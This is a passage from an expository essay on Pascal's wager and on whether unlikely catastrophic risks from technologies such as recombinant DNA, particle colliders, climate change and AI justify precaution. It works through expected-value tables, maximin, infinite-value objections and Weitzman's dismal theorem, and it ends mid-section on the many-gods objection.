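# Pascal's wager and catastrophic technological risk: when it is rational to act on an unlikely threat

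## Pascal's argument and how it is carried over to technology

Pascal's wager is an argument for religious commitment that the French mathematician and philosopher Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) left among his notes for an unfinished book, the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists, but that everyone must live either as a believer or as a nonbeliever. He argued that anyone who compares the possible gains and losses will choose to live as a believer, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite good given up for it.

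Since the 1970s people have reasoned in much the same way about technologies that might kill much or all of humanity. During the dispute over recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), Mazzocchi wanted a total ban on the research if there was "even the smallest possibility" of its producing a bacterium against which humans are helpless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lists this among the arguments derived from the wager, along with Anthony Kenny's suggestion in 1985 that nuclear Armageddon has infinite negative value. In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler took the physics laboratory CERN to court, arguing that its new collider might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists dismissed the danger as extremely unlikely but, as Leben notes in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), none of them declared it impossible.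 People have since made similar arguments about climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Critics reply that these arguments share the faults of Pascal's. Whether they are right depends on exactly how his argument works and what changes when it is applied to technology instead of God.

### Credence, value and the decision table

Decision theory is the study of how to choose under uncertainty. A person's credence in a claim is her degree of belief in it, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The utility of an outcome is a number representing how much she values it. A decision table has a row for each available act and a column for each way the world might be, and each cell gives the utility of the resulting outcome. To find the expected value of an act, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Philosophers often call this sum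 "expected utility".

Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The bettor wins $10 on heads and loses $1 on tails.

| | Heads (probability 0.5) | Tails (probability 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | 10 | −1 | 4.5 |
| Decline it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the bet has an expected value of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected value of 0. On the standard theory, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected value, so she should accept if she cares only about the money and values every dollar equally. She should accept even if the coin is strongly biased towards tails, as long as her credence in heads is above 1 in 11. She can therefore have good reason to take a bet she expects to lose.

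### The fragment "Infinite—nothing"

The wager fills a few pages under the heading "Infinite—nothing". The manuscript is two pieces of paper with handwriting running in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts, so commentators have had to work out where one argument stops and the next begins. The division below follows the philosopher Ian Hacking, whose 1972 article most later writers take as their starting point.

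In *Pensées*, Pascal writes that "reason can decide nothing here" and compares the question of God's existence to a coin that will land at the far end of an infinite distance. An imagined opponent objects that it is right not to bet at all. Pascal replies that "you must wager. It is not optional." For Pascal, wagering for God means adopting a way of life and keeping to it until death. Someone who puts off the decision lives without God in the meantime, and so has the same prospects as someone who has decided against.

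**The argument from superdominance.** Pascal then weighs the outcomes: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." In a table:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Everything gained | No change |
| Wager against God | Misery | No change |

One act superdominates another if its worst result is at least as good as the other's best result and it does strictly better in at least one state of the world. Here the worst result of wagering for God is no change, which is also the best result of wagering against. The bettor doesn't need to estimate how likely God is. She only has to give the possibility some credence, since a person certain that there is no God would expect to gain nothing by wagering for God.

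The opponent immediately objects that he may be wagering too much. A religious life requires giving something up, and Pascal himself speaks of a stake. If God does not exist, the believer has lost that stake for nothing and is worse off than the unbeliever. The two cells on the right are then no longer equal, so superdominance no longer holds.

Pascal replies with an argument from equal chances, which compares what the bettor stakes with what she could win. Suppose that the chances of winning and losing are even and that she stakes one life. If the prize is two lives, the gamble is worth ½ × 2 = 1 life, which equals her stake, so she may play or not. If the prize is three lives, the gamble is worth 1½ lives and she ought to play. In the wager itself the prize is an eternity of happy life, so she has even more reason to play.

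The problem with this argument is its assumption that God is as likely to exist as not, which Hacking called "a monstrous premiss". The assumption is hard to defend on the ground that we know nothing either way. A lottery ticket either wins or loses, but nobody concludes that its chance of winning is one half. Many of Pascal's readers did not think God's existence as likely as not, so the argument gives them no reason to wager.

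**The argument from any positive probability.** Pascal, however, does not need the one half. The prize is infinite and "what you stake is finite", so a much smaller chance will do. This is the argument that philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's wager". Its table, in the form now standard, is as follows:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
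| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

The letters f1, f2 and f3 stand for any finite numbers, so f1 may be well below f3 if religion is a heavy burden. The expected values are:

Wager for God: ∞ × *p* + f1 × (1 − *p*) = ∞

Wager against God: f2 × *p* + f3 × (1 − *p*) = a finite number

The top line is infinite for every ordinary *p* above zero, because a millionth of infinity is still infinity. But Pascal requires that there be only "a finite number of chances of loss" against the chance of gain, which excludes infinitesimal probabilities, those greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary fraction.

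Pascal also explains why a rational person may give up something certain for something uncertain. He points out that every gambler does so, and that the fair stake depends on the odds. The ratio of the stake to the net gain should equal the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. If the prize is 10 and the chance of winning is 1 in 5, the fair stake is 2, because the net gain is then 8 and both ratios are 1 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* show that this rule always sets the fair stake at the prize multiplied by its probability, which is the modern formula for expected value. By this rule, no finite stake is too high for an infinite prize.

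At the end of the fragment, Pascal withdraws the idea that wagering for God requires any sacrifice. He writes that the believer will be honest, humble, grateful and a sincere friend, and will "gain in this life" as well. If that is true, wagering for God is better whether or not God exists, so it is hardly a gamble. But this is a claim about what religious life is like, and for a reader who finds such a life a sacrifice, the case for wagering still rests on the argument from any positive probability.

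That argument has three premises:

1. The table is correct: wagering for God brings an infinite reward if God exists, and every other outcome has a finite value.
2. Rationality requires a credence in God's existence that is above zero (and not infinitesimal).
3. Rationality requires the act with the highest expected value, when there is one.

All three are in dispute. If the reward is infinite, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected value, so the argument gives no reason to prefer wagering outright. The many-gods objection is that the table leaves out other gods, some of whom might punish the conduct Pascal recommends. Some philosophers think that a rational person may treat a small enough probability as zero. Others doubt that anyone should assign a probability at all where, in Pascal's own words, reason can decide nothing. People also cannot believe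 at will, so Pascal advises the unbeliever to act as believers do, with holy water and masses, until belief follows.

### A dangerous technology in place of God

Pascal's wager resembles arguments for precaution, and reference works introduce the two in similar terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* sums up Pascal's advice as playing it safe rather than risking being sorry, while its *Precautionary Principles* opens with "better safe than sorry". A precautionary principle is a rule that allows or requires action against serious harm before science has established that the harm will occur. The strongest of the many such rules requires precaution whenever a catastrophe is possible, and the philosopher Neil Manson named it the "catastrophe principle". Turner and Hartzell (2004) write in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that one can read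 Pascal as recommending Christian belief as a precaution against a catastrophe in the afterlife.

For AI, Leben sets out the argument in three steps. Any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit; the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss; and there is a plausible chance of it; therefore the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. The word "plausible" is Leben's addition to Pascal. It sets a threshold that Rössler's black hole may fail to reach and that AI, in his view, passes. (Leben does not stop there. He thinks that humanity might also die out for lack of AI, that the two infinite losses cancel, and that the ordinary benefits then decide in favour of building it.)

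In the parallel table, *C* is the cost of the precaution and *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens. "The threat is real" means that the catastrophe will happen unless someone prevents it. We assume for now that the precaution always works.

| | The threat is real (probability *p*) | The threat is not real (probability 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | −*C* | −*C* |
| Do not take it | −*L* | 0 |

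Taking the precaution has an expected value of −*C*, and not taking it has an expected value of −*p* × *L*, so the precaution is better whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *L* is infinite, the precaution is better for any positive *p*, however large *C* is, as in Pascal's argument. In *Low Probability Gambles*, Friedman describes the same kind of conclusion, that any burden on people now alive is justified if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

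The table contains no superdominance, because the best outcome comes from taking no precaution against a threat that was never real. An advocate of precaution can reply, as Pascal did at the end of his fragment, that the safe course sacrifices almost nothing. Stuart (2025), in *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make in the Age of AI*, applies the wager to preparing education, labour markets and the law for AI, and describes the costs of preparation as modest compared with the risks. That may well be true of school reform, but the claim is much harder to defend for a ban on a technology with large benefits.

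Pascal's remark that the wager is not optional applies well to technological risk, because a government that waits for better evidence has in effect chosen not to act for as long as it waits. Three other parts of the argument change.

**A loss replaces the reward.** In Pascal's table, the infinite value is in the top row, as the reward for wagering. His text gives little support for an equally infinite punishment, since he writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy to the elect. The argument about technology puts its extreme value in the bottom row, as the loss that could follow from doing nothing. The arithmetic is the same with the sign reversed, but an infinite value is harder to justify. Salvation is endless by definition, whereas an existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *A Small Chance of Disaster*,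 Broome (2013) concludes that the badness of such a catastrophe must have a finite limit, because we are a finite species on a finite planet.

Once the loss *L* is finite, its size has to be estimated, and Broome's example of climate change shows that the estimate depends on a moral judgement as well as a forecast. He takes it that the warming we should expect will kill tens of millions of people. A climatic catastrophe might kill billions, but if its probability is 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths is again in the tens of millions. The expected harm from the catastrophe is far greater than the likely harm only if we also count the people who would never be born, who number tens of trillions on what he considers a very conservative estimate. Many people feel that adding people to the world is neither good nor bad in itself, and on that view it is unclear why the absence of these people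 should count as a loss.

Pascal's bettor risks her own worldly life for her own salvation, but decisions about dangerous technology also affect other people. Someone who builds the technology exposes people who never agreed to the risk, many of them not yet born, and someone who stops it deprives others of its benefits. "Precautionary measures are never free," Turner and Hartzell remark, and they criticise a well-known version of the precautionary principle for not specifying who should bear the burden. In one of Friedman's examples, following the argument would send all charitable spending to AI safety, leaving none for people it would have protected from malaria or famine. *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, by Haller, keeps the argument personal, as Pascal did, and offers self-interested reasons for precaution to readers unmoved by ethical arguments.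 However, self-interest is a weak motive where most of the harm would fall on later generations.

**People can investigate the probability.** Pascal's opponent asks whether there is any way to see the faces of the cards. Pascal mentions Scripture "and the rest", but his argument is designed not to depend on such evidence. With a technology, people can usually examine something, such as a mechanism, an experiment or a record of accidents in similar systems. In climate science, researchers had by 2013 published many probability distributions for the warming that would follow a doubling of greenhouse gases. In more than half of them, Broome reports, the chance of warming above 6.7°C was greater than 5 per cent. Later measurements can correct such a figure. Evidence about a machine not yet built is much thinner, but it too can grow, so waiting may have a value that it lacks for Pascal's bettor,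 who learns the answer only when it is too late to change the bet.

### The break-even rule

There is one more difference, and it affects the sums. Pascal's bettor cannot make God more or less likely to exist. A precaution, by contrast, is there to make the catastrophe less likely, and few precautions rule it out altogether. Let Δ (delta) be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe. Without it, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With it, the expected loss is (*p* − Δ) × *L*, plus the cost *C*. Subtracting one from the other gives the break-even rule, which says that a precaution is worth taking if

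Δ × *L* > *C*

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. The precaution is worth taking if 0.01 × *L* is greater than 1, which means the loss *L* must exceed 100 units. It saves 5 units on average if the loss would be 500 units, but only 0.6 units if the loss would be 60, which is less than it costs.

People already think this way about household risks. Broome observes that your house is unlikely to catch fire, but the damage would be so great that, even after allowing for the small chance, it may outweigh the price of a fire extinguisher, in which case you should buy one. An extinguisher reduces the damage from a fire rather than the chance of one. Turner and Hartzell call such measures mitigation, as distinct from prevention. The benefit of mitigation is the probability of the disaster multiplied by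 the reduction in the loss.

The overall probability *p* does not appear in the rule, so a reduction from 3 per cent to 2 is worth as much as one from 51 per cent to 50. But *p* limits the possible benefit, since no precaution can remove more risk than there is. Against a threat with a probability of 1 in 1,000, even a perfect precaution costing 1 unit is worthwhile only if the loss is above 1,000 units. Within that limit, the benefit depends heavily on how well the precaution works. Halving a 2 per cent risk lowers it by a full percentage point, while cutting a 20 per cent risk by a hundredth lowers it by only a fifth of a point. If the costs and potential losses are equal, the second precaution is the worse choice, although the threat it addresses is ten times as likely.

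## The view that possible ruin outweighs every ordinary cost

Several philosophers and risk theorists think the break-even rule is wrong to put a catastrophe on the same scale as every other loss. They hold that some losses are so complete that a real possibility of one justifies precaution at almost any cost. Some rely on an infinite loss, as Pascal relied on an infinite reward, while others argue from repeated exposure to the risk or from ignorance of the probabilities.

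### Priority for the bad prognosis

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas, whose book *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in English in 1984, started from the fact that technology now allows people to do apocalyptic damage to themselves and their descendants. He argued that in a gamble with the survival of humanity, the possible loss is infinite and the possible winnings are generally finite. Because the stakes are so large and our predictive knowledge is so weak, he thought decision makers should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", even if the grounds for hope are just as good. The rule covers only well-grounded possibilities of disaster, not "mere fearful fantasies". It still applies widely, because Jonas also forbade gambling with "the essence of man" and counted nuclear reactors as well as nuclear weapons among the apocalyptic threats.

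Some writers have taken Jonas to mean that evidence of harm deserves more weight than evidence of safety. Harris and Holm objected in 2002, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that anyone who discounts evidence in one direction will form distorted beliefs and may do more harm than good. The objection fails if Jonas's rule is about how to act, because a minister can believe the optimistic forecast and still plan for the pessimistic one.

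Haller makes the same separation in his argument, which he models on Pascal and the philosopher William James. Some models of global systems predict catastrophe if certain human activities continue, but these models are far from certain. Haller does not assume that the reader finds them convincing when he argues for precaution, just as Pascal did not assume that his reader believed in God.

The fullest defence of this way of reasoning is a workshop paper on climate policy, Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*. Rendall argues that policy debates often go wrong because people ask which theory is most likely to be true and then do whatever would be best if it were. In his example, a doctor can treat moderate acne with either of two drugs. The first is certain to relieve the condition but won't cure it. The second has a 90 per cent chance of clearing it up and a 10 per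 cent chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably turn out better, but the doctor should still prescribe the first.

Rendall takes another example from the economist Martin Weitzman. A homeowner consults two advisers about fire insurance. Suppose that one puts the chance of the house burning down this year at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000, and that she thinks the first adviser is more likely to be right, by 60 per cent to 40. The insurance costs $200 a year and would be worth $500,000 to her after a fire. Its expected value is

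(0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001) × $500,000 = $230

so she should buy it, although she sides with the adviser who calls it unnecessary. Most of the $230 comes from the theory she thinks less likely. Nothing in this sum is infinite, however, and the price still matters: if the premium were $250, she should decline.

### Ruin and repetition

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, go further and exclude some risks from cost–benefit analysis. They distinguish harm from ruin. A gambler who loses some of his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it cannot keep playing. The extinction of a species is also permanent. In probability theory, such a state is called an absorbing barrier because a process that reaches it cannot leave.

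Their main argument is about repetition. Someone who takes a tiny risk of ruin, survives, and judges the next tiny risk equally reasonable will eventually be ruined. If the chance of ruin is *r* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, and the chance of ruin within that time is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At 0.1 per cent a year the figures are:

| Years | Chance of ruin |
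|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The second row is close to a figure that Rendall quotes from the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. For its modelling, the review assumed that the chance of human extinction was about 10 per cent a century. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policy makers must treat "*any* genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

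The arithmetic is correct, but it does not justify that conclusion. A small risk grows into a large one only if it persists. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 0.2 per cent, and the risk from an experiment that nobody repeats does not compound at all. Where the risk does persist, the benefit of reducing it is still finite. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the average time to ruin is 1,000 years, and at 0.05 per cent it is 2,000. People can compare the extra thousand years, an enormous gain, with the cost of reducing the risk.

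Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on repetition. They measure harm as total destruction over time. Because ruin is permanent, they count its harm as infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. They apply this only to harm that could spread across the whole world. Their test is whether a system has fat tails, meaning that extreme events are common enough for a single one to dominate the total. Human weight has thin tails, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth has fat tails, since one person can own more than the poorest two billion. Tightly connected systems produce fat tails because a failure in one place sets off others. On this basis they call for severe limits on genetically modified organisms, but treat the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited.

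They also set aside ordinary natural variation, because the Earth has survived trillions of such variations over 3 billion years and the chance of ruin from them is "practically" zero. That judgement is sensible but inconsistent with their own mathematics, because if the harm is infinite, a chance that is practically zero counts as much as a large one.

### The best worst case

The maximin rule also supports a strong principle of precaution, without using infinity or probabilities. Under this rule, one chooses the act whose worst outcome is best. If a precaution is sure to work, its worst outcome is the cost *C*, and the worst outcome of going without it is the loss *L*. Maximin therefore favours the precaution whenever *L* is greater than *C*.

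As a general rule for decisions it is far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an act that yields 7 or 6, depending on how the world turns out, with an act that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible 8 units to protect a single one, and it does so even if the better scenario has a probability of 99 per cent. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confined the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

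1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any such knowledge is extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The alternatives that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks that buying insurance meets these conditions, and that the dispute about climate policy is really about whether they hold. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two ways to support such rules. One is ambiguity aversion, on which a person who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Gardiner's first condition suggests ambiguity aversion.

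The conditions make the rule plausible but also much narrower. The rule applies only when someone knows too little to say how likely a catastrophe is but enough to call it realistic. Hopster notes that most writers on precaution accept some requirement that the threat be realistic, which the philosopher Henry Shue named the "anti-paranoia requirement". The second condition is harder to meet for a technology such as AI. It fails for the many people who care a great deal about the medicines and wealth they expect from AI.

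A further difficulty arises when the precaution may fail. The encyclopedia uses Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might be useless, but it would harm land animals that drink the water in every case. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. If the chemical is added, the worst outcome is that the lake dies anyway, at −17, compared with −12 if nothing is done. Maximin therefore favours doing nothing, which Hansson accepts as the cautious choice. Applied strictly, maximin rules out any safety measure that might not work, because the worst outcome of such a measure is the catastrophe plus the harm or expense of the measure itself.

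Some writers prefer minimax regret. Under this rule, a person compares each act with the best they could have done in the same circumstances, then chooses the act whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. For the lake, the largest shortfall is 5 if they add the chemical and 7 if they do not, so they should add it. This rule handles fallible precautions better, but it requires numbers for the outcomes, so the choice again depends on the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution.

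### Why an infinite loss cannot rank precautions

The strongest claims, those of Jonas and of Taleb and his colleagues, rest on an infinite or "effectively infinite" loss. Antony Duff (1986) and Hájek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003), showed that such values undermine Pascal's own argument. Hájek grants all of Pascal's premises, which most critics had attacked, and argues that the conclusion still does not follow.

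Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. The expected value of this mixed strategy, as decision theorists call a choice left to chance, is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite number) = ∞

which is the same as the expected value of wagering outright. The same holds if she wagers only when a die lands on six, or only when her lottery ticket wins. Hájek then points out that no coin is necessary. Someone who ignores Pascal and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up religious anyway, and that chance multiplied by infinity is infinite too. So has someone who does all he can to avoid belief, because he might fail. Every act has the same expected value, and the theory recommends none of them over the others.

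For technology the consequence is worse than it may look at first. Suppose that the loss is infinite and that a safety measure would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. The expected values are:

Without the measure: 0.10 × −∞ = −∞

With the measure: 0.09 × −∞ − *C* = −∞

So the measure appears to achieve nothing, even if it is free and cuts the risk to one in a billion. The break-even rule does not help, although Δ multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite and exceeds any cost. The rule comes from subtracting one expected loss from another, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. An infinite loss seemed to justify precaution in the simple table only because the precaution there always worked, so its row contained no risk. Hardly any real precaution is certain to work, and a cautious person should not assign a probability of exactly zero to its failure.

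Doing nothing also has some chance of ending well. Rendall imagines an American government that tears up its climate commitments and burns as much fossil fuel as it can. The policy might provoke so much anger that voters elect the country's first Green government. That is unlikely, but if the stakes are infinite, even a small chance gives the policy infinite expected value.

Monton replied in 2011, in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, that if the coin lands tails, the person tossing it has the same reason to toss again, so she will eventually get heads and wager for God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robertson answered with a sequence of dice that have 4, 9, 16 and more sides, for which the chance of ever wagering is only one half, and the exchange has continued. Whoever is right, Monton's reply does not help with technological risk, because it concerns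 whether someone eventually takes the recommended action, while the difficulty here is deciding which of two imperfect safety measures to recommend.

Thinking that the loss is probably finite is not enough either. A person who gives even a tiny credence to an infinite stake must multiply that credence by infinity, and then all her options tie again. The same encyclopedia calls this problem Pascal's Revenge.

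### The repairs and what they cost

The obvious repair is to rank acts by probability. George Schlesinger proposed in 1994 that when several acts have infinite expected value, a rational person should choose the one most likely to bring the infinite reward. By the same principle, a person facing infinite losses should choose the act with the smallest chance of catastrophe, so a 9 per cent chance is preferable to a 10 per cent chance.

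Hardly anyone would disagree with that verdict, but it needs a justification, and *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha, 2007) explains why. The usual reason for maximising expected value is a theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, numbers can represent the value she gives to each outcome, and she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. One axiom is that a greater chance of the better prize makes a gamble better. Another is that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Both axioms fail when the prize is infinite, because a 1 per cent chance of it is as good as a 99 per cent chance, and any chance of it is better than the middle outcome. The infinite prize in Pascal's table therefore removes the usual justification for his rule of choice, and Schlesinger's principle looks ad hoc unless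 somebody can supply a new theory.

Bartha replaces the single number usually assigned to each outcome with relative utilities, which are ratios that measure how much better one outcome is than another when both are compared with a third. Salvation can then be infinitely better than a pleasant life, while a 50 per cent chance of salvation is worth half as much as certain salvation. Similarly, a 10 per cent chance of an infinite loss is 10/9 as bad as a 9 per cent chance of the same loss.

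Hájek constructs four valid versions of the wager. One replaces ∞ with an infinite number from John Conway's system of surreal numbers, in which half of an infinite number is smaller than the whole. Another gives every outcome an earthly score and a heavenly score, and counts the earthly score only when the heavenly scores are equal. A third compares the average value per unit of time over an endless future. The last uses a finite reward large enough to persuade even the most sceptical person who gives God's existence any ordinary positive probability.

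He then argues that none of the four substitutes for ordinary infinity helps Pascal. Salvation is supposed to be the best thing possible, so adding to it should not improve it. Ordinary infinity has this property, since ∞ + 1 = ∞, but half of infinity is also infinity, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has the same expected value as wagering for God outright. The substitutes give a half chance of salvation less value than certain salvation, but each also allows for a reward better than salvation. He concludes that any version of the wager is either invalid or untrue to Pascal's idea of God's reward. Bartha accepts this reasoning for theories that give each outcome a single value, but claims that it does not apply to theories that use ratios.

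An advocate of precaution need not take sides, because the dilemma depends on a theological premise, and precaution does not require the parallel premise that human extinction is the worst thing possible. A future in which people survive in permanent misery might well be worse. The advocate can therefore use a surreal number, say ω, for the loss. The safety measure then gains 0.01 × ω − *C*, which is positive and restores the ranking.

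The measure's net expected value is positive for every finite cost *C*, even if the measure lowered the risk by only a billionth of a percentage point and cost most of the world's income. Ranking by probability alone has the same result, as does using two scores if survival replaces the heavenly one. These repairs give a reason to prefer more safety to less, but no reason to stop seeking more. Only Hájek's last version avoids this, by making the loss finite.

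### Unbounded expectations without an infinite loss

In 2009 Weitzman, in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that any outcome is infinitely bad. His result is known as the dismal theorem. The idea is that an expected loss can grow without limit if very large losses do not become unlikely fast enough, as the following invented figures show:

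| Loss | Probability, fat tail | Contribution | Probability, thinner tail | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| and so on | | total has no limit | | total about 1.11 |

Every loss in the table is finite, but with the fat tail, each further row adds another unit to the expected loss. The rows never end, so the expected loss grows without limit.

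Weitzman gives a reason to expect fat tails in problems of this kind. Researchers have to estimate the parameters of the probability distribution for global warming from limited data, and allowing for error in those estimates makes extreme outcomes more probable. Further evidence reduces this effect but does not remove it. Existing knowledge also does not put a narrow bound on the damage. In the standard economic models, a given loss hurts people more the poorer they already are, so the harm rises steeply as consumption approaches zero. From a review of 22 climate studies, Weitzman inferred a small but significant chance of 10 or even 20 degrees of warming. He concluded that catastrophe might dominate the calculation, and that cost–benefit analysis is very hard to use when the expected loss has no finite value.

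The economist William Nordhaus (2010) disagreed, describing the theorem as holding only "under limited conditions" on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. Rendall reports that Nordhaus also doubted the catastrophe itself, arguing that it would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably severe damage, and scientists and governments that were improbably slow to react to the danger signs. Nordhaus wrote that people who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety" about endless infinitely bad outcomes, and might even fight preventive wars against barely visible threats in the far future.

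The point about slow reactions is a good one for climate change, which develops over decades and gives warning, but it would carry less weight against a catastrophe that happened quickly. Nordhaus is right that the unlimited result depends on special assumptions. It disappears once the loss has an upper limit, and there must be one if Broome is right that a finite species on a finite planet can lose only so much. But the problem remains, because the expected loss depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and she has little evidence to guide her. In the table above, the expected loss is 6 if the worst possible loss is a million and 12 if it is a trillion. Weitzman seems to have regarded this problem as the important part. Later in the debate, he wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the particular form he had given them (Weitzman 2011).

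### Munthe's black hole

Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, asks how much time and money a society should spend on a catastrophe that it knows to be possible but understands poorly. For ordinary risks, it investigates until making a decision matters more than further certainty, as a licensing authority for medicines does. But if the threat is the end of everything valuable, no decision seems to matter more than making sure, so there is never a good moment to stop investigating. Each such scenario is a black hole that takes resources people could have used for anything else. Insisting on the cheapest effective measures, as some defenders of precaution do, does not solve this problem, because it leaves open how much safety to aim for.

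Munthe compares this argument to Pascal's wager. He says that people who make it about extinction should explain either what limits the spending or why they do not also follow Pascal and go to mass. The mathematician Olle Häggström offered three replies. The first was that there are too many religions for the wager to favour one, and the second was that religious claims are much less well supported than the scientific scenarios. Munthe answers that extinction scenarios are just as numerous and that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary. Häggström's third reply was that he and others like him want only a moderate amount of research. Munthe is not sure this is true, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that such threats should be a "global priority". Even if it is true, Munthe asks what could justify wanting only a moderate amount when the stakes are as great as they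 say.

Munthe suggests two ways to limit precaution. The first is to set an absolute standard for a "good enough" option, beyond which further safety becomes much harder to justify. A society would then not have to give up clean drinking water or its fight against antibiotic resistance to pay for moving to other stars to escape meteorites. He admits that nobody has worked out what counts as good enough. The second is to give any programme of precaution end points and exit points from the beginning, because people rarely start on vast and vague projects and rarely stop once they have started. Munthe slightly prefers this suggestion, since the limits can be somewhat arbitrary and still work. Such limits would certainly help a government control its spending, but they do not explain why the spending should stop where it does.

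When the possible loss is finite and each unit of spending reduces the risk by less than the one before, there can be a point at which further spending is no longer worthwhile. For example, if a catastrophe would cost 1 million units, the first unit of spending lowers its probability by 1 in 10,000, and each further unit achieves half as much as the one before, then the first unit is worth 100, the second 50, and so on. The seventh is still worth about 1.6, but the eighth is worth less than it costs, so spending should stop at seven. If the loss were a thousand times greater, spending should rise to 17 units, which is still far from everything. The right amount to spend therefore depends on how quickly the returns fall as well as on the size of the loss, and returns will not always fall as quickly as in this example. If the loss is infinite or surreal, spending never stops being worthwhile,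 provided that each extra unit still lowers the probability by some non-infinitesimal amount.

### What remains when the loss is finite

Rendall thinks that the devastation of the planet or the extinction of humanity would be far worse than any disaster in recorded history, but still finitely bad. He thinks this makes precautionary reasoning possible, because probabilities matter when the possible loss is finite. Burning more fossil fuel and burning less might each conceivably end in disaster, but the two possibilities do not cancel out, because higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous through a well-understood mechanism.

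Much of the original case survives this change. It can still be right to act on a theory that one thinks is probably false, as in the case of the homeowner with her two advisers. A risk that recurs every year still deserves more attention than its yearly figure alone would justify. Rendall also keeps Jonas's principle, but only as a rule of thumb for a few truly apocalyptic threats. He thinks people should follow this rule because they would do worse by calculating afresh each time. He counts nuclear war among these threats and thinks the list is short for now.

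If the harm is finite, the mere possibility of ruin is not enough to justify acting. A very small probability may still matter, but showing that it does requires weighing it by the size of the loss. Before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and Rendall thinks he was right to take the danger seriously even at odds of about three in a million. In a world of 8 billion people, those odds give an expected loss of about 24,000 lives, without counting anyone not yet born.

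The hard cases are those in which nobody knows whether an action raises or lowers the risk of ruin, let alone by how much. Rendall borrows one from the philosopher Jon Elster. Television signals leak into space and might attract visitors, who could destroy the Earth or save it from some other disaster. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. If someone has a vague hunch that destruction is slightly more probable, should that decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*? Rendall takes the question seriously and suggests that it sounds absurd partly because people are used to television. But someone with so weak a hunch could easily have thought rescue more probable instead, and the same reasoning would then have required the broadcasts to continue.

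## The view that opposite wagers defeat each other

The puzzle about television signals has the same form as one of the oldest objections to Pascal's wager. In 1746 the French philosopher Denis Diderot dismissed the wager by remarking that "An imam could say just the same" (The New Republic's translation). Pascal meant his argument to lead to the Catholic Church, but it works equally well for any religion that promises its followers an infinite reward. An opposite wager is an argument of the same form for the contrary act. Some critics of precaution hold that every wager on an unlikely catastrophe has an equally good opposite, so that neither gives anyone a reason to act.

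### Many gods

In Pascal's table, the column for God's nonexistence covers many possibilities, including the existence of some other god. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan divides that column as follows. Each *f* is a finite number, which may differ from cell to cell.

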